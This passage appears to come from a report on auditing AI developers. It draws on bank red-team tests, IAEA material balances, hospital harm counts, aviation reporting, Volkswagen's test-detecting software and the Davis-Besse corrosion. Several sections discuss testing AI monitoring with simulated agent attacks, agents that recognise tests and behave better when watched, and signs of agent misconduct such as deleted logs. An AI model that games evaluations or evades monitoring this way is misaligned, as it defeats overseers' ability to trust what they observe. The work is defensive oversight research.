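- The control team is a small group of the bank's employees who know about it. They manage the risks and can stop the test.
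- A test manager from the public authority checks that the test follows the rules.

The defenders are not told about the test because people who expect an attack watch their screens more closely than usual. The control team is therefore needed so that somebody knows it is a test if the defenders notice the attack and prepare to call the police or disconnect the payment system.

If the attackers get stuck, the control team may give them help, such as a working password, so that the test also covers the later stages of an attack. The report should mention this help, because readers may otherwise think the attackers got in unaided, when the test shows what an intruder could do once inside.

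After the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders about it. The attackers describe what they did and when, and the defenders check their own records to see what they noticed about each step. The two teams then replay the attack together.

### Comparing the attackers' log with the defenders' log

Here is an invented example of that comparison. "Detected" means the defenders got an alert or a warning from a colleague, and "reported" means they opened an incident.

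| Day | Attackers' log | Defenders' log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sent a false invoice to 15 employees | An employee forwarded it, and staff opened an incident | Detected and reported |
| 4 | Ran a hidden program on one laptop | Alert, which an analyst closed as a false alarm | Detected, not reported |
| 9 | Copied saved passwords from the laptop | Nothing | Missed |
| 16 | Used one of the passwords to enter a file server | The server recorded the login, but there was no alert | Missed |
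| 23 | Searched the network for the payment system | Alert, and staff opened an incident | Detected and reported |
| 30 | Gave themselves administrator rights | Alert, which an analyst took for maintenance | Detected, not reported |
| 41 | Entered the payment system | Nothing | Missed |
| 44 | Nothing | Alert about a large download at a branch | No match |

The defenders detected four of the attackers' seven actions and reported two. If the bank had only the defenders' incident reports, it would see two attacks that staff had noticed and dealt with. If it had only the attackers' log, it would know that the attackers reached the payment system but not that the defenders had two good chances to stop them earlier.

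The comparison also shows what to fix. On days 4 and 30 the technology raised an alert that the analysts misjudged, so more sensors would not have helped. On day 16 the evidence was already in the server's records, so the bank could add an alert for such logins. On days 9 and 41 the bank had no record of the activity and needs a new way to monitor it.

The unmatched alert on day 44 may be a false alarm or an action the attackers forgot to log. Because it may also come from a real intruder, the control team should compare alerts with the attackers' log during the test instead of waiting until the end.

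The percentages mean little with only seven actions. Even if the actions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 18% to 90%. But each action made the next one possible, so they were not independent. The log is much better for finding gaps than for estimating how often the bank would catch an attacker.

### Running the same test at an AI developer

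An AI developer could copy most of this arrangement. An outside tester would take an agent's place, with the permissions agents normally have, while the staff who read the alarms worked as usual. Only three or four employees would know about the test. METR's attacks on monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI already cover the attacker's role, and comparing the logs as well would show whether staff respond when the monitoring detects an attack. Confidentiality need not prevent such a test, since Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information, under controlled terms, with penetration testers hired to break into their systems.

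Choosing scenarios is more difficult. Banks can copy attackers whose methods investigators have studied for years, but AI developers have only a few real incidents to learn from. A person may also be bad at imitating an AI agent, and would certainly be bad at imitating 1,200 agents working together. The developer could let agents play the attackers if those agents cannot alter the log of their own actions.

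Timing is also a problem, because a bank's main systems may change little during a 12-week test, while an AI developer may replace its model before the attackers have written their report. The developer could run shorter tests more often and focus them on its monitoring and staff, which probably change more slowly than its models. Many developers also use AI models to read the alarms, and such a model may recognise the attack as a test even if nobody tells it.

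Developers should be especially careful about alerts from their own tests. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test that had triggered one. A bank's control team would have asked whether the test was supposed to include the action that caused the alert.

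## What nuclear inspection, hospitals, aviation and car testing show

When a bank tests its defences, the attackers and defenders keep separate logs of the same events. Observers in other industries often have fewer overlapping records to compare. A nuclear inspector may have only a state's accounts and a few samples, and a hospital may have only the mistakes its staff chose to report. People in these industries have learned, sometimes through serious failures, how much a single observer can miss and that people can see a discrepancy for years without acting on it.

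### Balancing a nuclear plant's accounts

Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Each plant operator keeps accounts of its material, a national authority checks them and reports to the IAEA, and IAEA inspectors check both. They examine records, weigh containers, take samples, and use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone moved material between visits.

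The accounts work like a shop's stocktaking. The glossary of safeguards terms from the IAEA (2022) defines the material unaccounted for, or MUF, as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock that staff measured at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock they measured at the end. If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, it should have 210 kg left. If staff find only 204 kg, the MUF is 6 kg.

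Reactor fuel stays in pieces that inspectors can count, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. But a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium, so staff have to measure liquids and powders, and no measurement is exact. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% when such a plant closes its balance. For a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, that is 8 kg.

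By coincidence, 8 kg of plutonium is also what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb. Suppose inspectors investigate only when the MUF is so large that measurement error would produce it less than 5% of the time. They would ignore any MUF below 1.645 × 8 = 13.2 kg. If somebody took 8 kg during the year, inspectors would have about a 26% chance of noticing. That chance would reach 95% only if the loss were about 26 kg, more than three significant quantities.

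Closing the balance more often helps against a sudden theft. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable*. If the 1% error also applied to monthly balances, which is optimistic, the standard error would be only 0.67 kg, and a missing 8 kg would be obvious. But a thief could instead take 0.67 kg a month, or 8 kg over a year. If the monthly errors were random, they would partly cancel out, leaving an error for the year of 0.67 × √12, or about 2.3 kg, and the loss would still stand out. But if the same badly calibrated scale caused the error every month, the error for the year would again be 8 kg, as large as the loss. Using several auditors with a shared blind spot has the same weakness, because their errors don't cancel out either.

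A study in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that inspectors at a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year could not meet the detection goals for slow theft unless the designers added features to make inspection easier. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued more generally that the International Atomic Energy Agency could not meet its goals at large plutonium plants, for both technical and political reasons. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts his argument.

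The IAEA gets an extra check when material moves between plants, because the sender and the receiver each measure it. If the sender records 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, inspectors have a 5 kg difference to explain. Neither this check nor the material balance equation detects material that a state never declared, because the accounts still balance when a secret batch is missing from every term.

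An AI auditor could draw up a similar balance for computing power. She would take the total capacity of the developer's chips, subtract the training runs, tests and customer use shown in the developer's records, and ask the developer to explain the rest. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power in the information that auditors should be able to see. The balance could help auditors check a developer's claim that it has no undisclosed model, which is otherwise very hard to check. It would have the same limits as the nuclear one. If a company with 500,000 chips could account for their use only to within 1%, it could use 5,000 chips for a secret project without anyone noticing. The balance would also miss any chips that the company never listed.

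### North Korea's two gloves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992. On May 4 it sent the IAEA its first declaration, which listed several plants that the agency had not officially known about, according to a United Nations account. One was an unfinished reprocessing plant that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea said it had used the plant once, in 1990, to separate plutonium from damaged fuel rods. It reported separating about 100 grams, which is far too little for a bomb.

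Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and swabbed the insides of the sealed glove boxes where staff had handled the plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three ways the results contradicted the declaration.

The dates did not match. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241, and half of it is gone after about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the decay works like a clock that starts again each time. After t years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is

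2^(t / 14.3) − 1

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 can be used to date when plutonium was separated. The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the traces should have had the same age. The wipe samples suggested that it had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

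The plutonium also did not match the waste. Plutonium separated from fuel should have the same mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the element) as the traces left in the waste from that fuel. The share of plutonium-240 differed, which suggested that North Korea had processed other fuel rods too. The fuel also seemed to have been in the reactor for longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, so it would have contained more plutonium.

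Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in a briefing published by the agency (1993) that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like "two gloves which don't match". To match them, there should also have been some undeclared waste and some undeclared plutonium.

Waste is harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. The IAEA therefore wanted to see two places near the plant where the missing waste might be. Inspectors had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment in it. American satellite photographs from earlier years showed that the building also had a lower storey, since hidden by earth piled around it. Photographs of the other site showed an apparent waste store being covered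 with soil and newly planted trees.

North Korea refused to let inspectors into either site. It said that both were military and objected that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The objection had some merit, because the third party, the United States, was hardly neutral. But the IAEA's own samples had already given it reason to look for more waste, so it could justify a visit without relying on the photographs alone. Similarly, an AI auditor who receives a tip from a developer's competitor can defend acting on it much more easily if the developer's own records already contain an inconsistency.

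### What the samples could not prove

The samples were strong evidence that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but they did not show how much plutonium was missing, because a trace from a second batch proves that the batch existed but not how large it was. Inspectors considered two explanations. If North Korea had processed more fuel from a small research reactor than it had declared, the missing amount was a few tens of grams at most. If it had taken extra fuel from its larger reactor, the amount could be several kilograms.

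North Korea said that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly allowed for differences in how much the fuel had been irradiated. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove box measurements. Using intelligence, he estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg. He also warned that such estimates could be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who guessed too low.

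The best remaining evidence was the fuel in the larger reactor. In 1994 the IAEA asked to choose a few hundred rods from known positions in the core and measure them, to find out whether they had been there since 1986. North Korea unloaded the reactor quickly and offered to let inspectors sample the rods afterwards, in the storage pond. The IAEA refused, because nobody could then tell where each rod had come from, and without their positions the rods could not settle the question. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) says the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

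According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency's governing board found that North Korea was breaking its agreement by refusing access, and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The board did not claim that North Korea had built a bomb, so it could report the case to the Security Council without waiting for proof, which North Korea could have withheld.

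The IAEA still grades its conclusions in this way. In 2024 it had extra rights of access in 137 of the states with full inspection agreements. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of these, but for 61 others it could vouch only for the material they had declared. Sometimes it draws no conclusion at all. The European Union noted that the agency could draw none for 2025 about previously known material at several Iranian facilities. In February 2026 the agency stopped all its inspections in Iran because of the war there, and by June it had carried out only one since, at a nuclear power station, according to a statement by its head (IAEA, 2026). AI auditors could use the same three grades. "We found nothing wrong in what the company showed us" is a much weaker statement than "we found nothing wrong", and an auditor who could not look should be able to report that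 they reached no conclusion.

### Three ways of counting harm in hospitals

Hospitals offer an unusually direct comparison, because researchers can apply several methods to the same patients. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...*, took a random sample of 795 adults who had stayed in three large American hospitals in October 2004. They looked for adverse events, which are injuries that medical care caused or contributed to, and compared three sources:

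- voluntary reports by hospital staff;
- automated indicators, in which a computer searches the billing codes for likely injuries;
- structured record review, in which trained reviewers search each patient's file for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, and investigate what happened. A doctor then checks their findings.

| Harm to the patient | Record review | Automated indicators | Staff reports | Total |
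|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 | 227 |
| Temporary, needed a hospital stay or a longer one | 124 | 7 | 2 | 133 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Needed action to save the patient's life | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| All events | 354 | 35 | 4 | 393 |

Record review found 90% of the events and staff reports found 1%, even though the researchers had chosen these hospitals because they had well-established safety programmes, which included reporting systems. A manager who relied on the four staff reports would have thought that harm was very rare, when about a third of the patients had been harmed.

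In every row of the table, the three methods' counts add up exactly to the total. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method, and the article does not state which. If there was no overlap between record review and the automated indicators, the capture–recapture formula would give (355 × 36) / 1 − 1, or about 12,800 events. That is 16 injuries per patient, which is hardly believable. A more likely reason for such a small overlap is that the two methods detect different kinds of event, in which case the formula does not apply.

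If the counts do reflect separate discoveries, the weaker methods were still worth having, because the best method overall missed some of the worst events. The automated indicators found only 9% of all events but four of the eight deaths, and two of the four staff reports concerned permanent harm. These numbers are too small to show that either method is particularly good at finding severe cases, and Classen and colleagues did not think either was.

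At one hospital, a separate team led by a doctor read all the available records on the patients, including their earlier medical history. Measured against this review, the trigger method identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, the automated indicators 5.8%, and staff reports none. The comparison probably overstates how well the trigger method works, because both reviews relied on written records and would miss any injury that nobody wrote down. Classen and colleagues mention that studies in which researchers watch care directly find more harm. The researchers all had ties to the institute that developed the trigger method and paid for part of the study.

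The total is high partly because the study defined harm more broadly than earlier studies did and included injuries that nobody could have prevented. The broader definition affects the claim that a third of patients suffered harm much more than it does the comparison between methods.

A developer that relies on its staff to report what AI agents do wrong may be in the same position as these hospitals. An auditor could take a random sample of agent sessions and search them for triggers, such as a deleted log, a password the agent had not used before or an employee stopping the agent halfway through a task. If she finds 30 incidents in sessions from which staff reported one, the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of incidents. The reports can still help her learn what an incident looked like to the people who were there.

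### Pilots, flight recorders and observers

Aviation has put more effort than most industries into getting people to report safety problems. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

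The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded by setting up a national system for confidential reports. Pilots did not trust the FAA with evidence of their own mistakes, so NASA has run the system since 1976. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names before it shares a report. FAA rules also bar the agency from using a report against the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it in another way, provided the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

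Many airlines also copy the data from their aircraft after ordinary flights. Software flags unusual events, such as an approach that was too fast. A representative of the pilots' union often controls access to the crew's names and can ask the crew privately what happened. The FAA promises not to use data from an approved programme to punish anyone, except for crimes or deliberate violations.

Some airlines add a third source, the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights. They note the difficulties the crew faced, the errors it made and how it dealt with them. The crew can refuse to take part, and the observers record no names. The airline's managers and its pilots' union sponsor the audit together.

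Suppose some of an airline's flights approach a certain airport too fast. Flight data might show that this happened on 40 of 10,000 landings, although only three crews reported it. Those crews may explain in their reports that controllers had asked them to keep their speed up. An observer might notice that first officers see the problem but hesitate to tell the captain. The flight data would not show this hesitation, and a captain who never knew about it could not report it. The airline needs the data to know how common the problem is, and the reports and observations to decide whether to talk to the controllers or retrain the crews.

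Each source has a weakness that another can partly offset. Crews can report only what they noticed. A recorder measures speed but not the reason for it. Observers see only a small sample of flights, and crews probably behave better when someone is watching, just as a model may when it recognises a test. The airline can check for this by comparing the flight data from observed flights with the data from all the others.

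Pilots do not take this protection for granted. In 2008 a reporting programme at American Airlines lapsed after the company and the pilots' union disagreed about when managers could discipline a pilot who had filed a report. Employees of AI developers have no protection as clear as the FAA's rules. Under California's law, an employee's protection depends on whom she tells and how grave the danger is, whereas a pilot can report even a minor slip to an organisation known in advance. Developers could copy the ten-day rule without waiting for a new law, by promising not to punish an employee for an unintentional mistake that she promptly reports to an agreed outsider.

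### Volkswagen's explanations

Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed the official US emissions tests. These tests take place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of such cars in ordinary traffic. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW, drove them on five kinds of route, and published the results in May 2014.

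On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the standard when researchers tested them in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. A BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so the portable equipment and the difficulty of real-world driving could not easily explain the Volkswagens' results.

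According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued on September 18, 2015, Volkswagen then blamed various technical faults and unexpected driving conditions for about a year. In December 2014 it recalled the cars to update their software. A company with an ordinary fault might have done the same, and the regulators could not yet tell the difference.

California tested each explanation. If the update had fixed a fault, the cars should have been clean afterwards, but laboratory and road tests found only a limited improvement. The excess emissions should have disappeared indoors if hills, weather or driving style had caused them. California's engineers put a car back on the rollers and repeatedly drove one part of the official test. The emissions rose as the test went on, even though the exhaust system was hot enough to clean them.

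This was a clever test because it changed almost nothing except the length of the drive. The drive no longer matched the official pattern, but the car faced no new hills or weather. The regulators shared their results with Volkswagen in July 2015, asked for an explanation, and made it clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without one.

On September 3, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the official test. The software used clues such as the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, it turned the emission controls fully on. At other times the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

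Volkswagen had known the answer all along. According to the statement of facts it accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, its staff had used the recall to make the software better at recognising tests, and an employee first told the regulators the truth in August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions.

The repeated test is the most useful part of the Volkswagen case for an AI auditor. She can change something that should not matter in a standard evaluation that a model passes, such as its length, its formatting or the order of the tasks. If the model then behaves much worse, she should suspect that its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. This would not show that the developer had cheated, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose.

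### The hole at Davis-Besse

Regulators in the Volkswagen case had two results that disagreed, whereas three observers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio agreed for years that nothing serious was wrong.

The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid. Some of it leaked through cracks in a nozzle, a metal tube that passed through the reactor vessel's steel lid, and the acid ate into the lid. In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzle noticed that it moved. They found a hole more than six inches deep beneath the deposits around it. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was left to hold back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

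Staff had seen plenty of signs. Boric acid had clogged the building's air coolers, and the filters on radiation monitors had to be changed far more often than usual because rust was collecting in them. During a shutdown in 2000, workers photographed reddish-brown deposits on the lid but did not remove all of them before the reactor restarted.

The operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, thought the acid came from leaking joints above the lid, a familiar and less serious problem. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies review one another's plants, visited regularly but also missed the corrosion. The NRC's inspectors worked at the site and had access to the plant's reports, including the one with the photographs.

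In August 2001 the NRC became worried about cracked nozzles at similar reactors and asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002.

The observers shared several assumptions:

- Boric acid does little damage on a hot lid, because the water evaporates and leaves a dry powder.
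- The deposits came from the joints and not from a nozzle.
- The operator's earlier inspections had covered the lid well enough to rule out a serious leak.
- If a nozzle did crack, the main danger was that the nozzle itself would break, so nobody was looking for a hole in the lid.

All of these were wrong at Davis-Besse. The NRC had warned plants about boric acid corrosion as early as 1988. Staff could have tested all of these by cleaning the lid completely and checking where new deposits appeared, but they could reach it only through small openings, and the company had repeatedly put off cutting larger ones.

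The assumption about earlier inspections was the most damaging because it made the regulator depend on the operator. In 2006 FirstEnergy's subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The NRC had let the plant keep running partly on the word of a company that wanted to keep it running, so it had less independent evidence than it seemed to have.

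Dishonesty explains only part of the failure. An NRC-appointed task force concluded in September 2002 that the NRC, the plant and the wider industry had all failed to learn from earlier leaks elsewhere. It also found that the NRC had not put together information it already had. One inspector might know about the filters and another about the deposits, and neither fact was alarming enough on its own.

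An auditor can look for this by asking each observer why a recurring warning is harmless. If the developer's staff, an outside evaluator and a regulator all say the alerts come from the test environment, she should still check that explanation by tracing some of the alerts to their source.

### From noticing a discrepancy to acting on it

| Case | What made the discrepancy visible | What made someone act |
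|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Samples of plutonium and waste that should have matched | The IAEA's board could treat refused access as a violation |
| Hospitals | Three methods applied to the same patients | Nothing required it; the researchers hoped to influence policy |
| Aviation | Reports, recordings and observers covering the same kind of flight | Airlines, unions and the regulator had agreed beforehand how to use the information |
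| Volkswagen | The same cars tested on the road and in the laboratory | Regulators would not approve new models without an explanation |
| Davis-Besse | A nozzle that moved during a repair | A hole that nobody could explain away |

In North Korea, the hospitals and the Volkswagen tests, people found the discrepancy by comparing two observations of the same thing. The inspectors compared plutonium and waste that supposedly came from the same fuel, and the researchers in West Virginia compared results from the same cars. At Davis-Besse, people had many observations but no such pair. Nobody compared the rust in the filters with what the leaking joints should have produced, so each observer could fit the odd finding into the usual explanation.

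Better evidence did not always lead to faster action. The Volkswagen results were clear in May 2014, but the company disputed them for more than a year. The dispute ended because the burden was on Volkswagen to explain the difference in its old models' results, and leaving it unexplained was enough to block sales of the new models.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency's staff had in effect wanted proof that Davis-Besse was unsafe before they would close it, although the law allowed them to close it if they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe. The inspector general also found that the cost of a closure to FirstEnergy had influenced the decision. The staff could not get the proof while the reactor was running, because it was under the deposits on the reactor's lid.

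In 1993 the IAEA's board acted on North Korea's refusal itself, though it could not force the country to open the sites to inspectors. An AI auditor has even less power than the IAEA. But a developer, its board or a regulator could agree in advance to block a model's release, or wider permissions for an agent, while a serious discrepancy remains unexplained. The developer would then have a reason to find the explanation quickly, and the auditor would not have to prove that the worst explanation is true.
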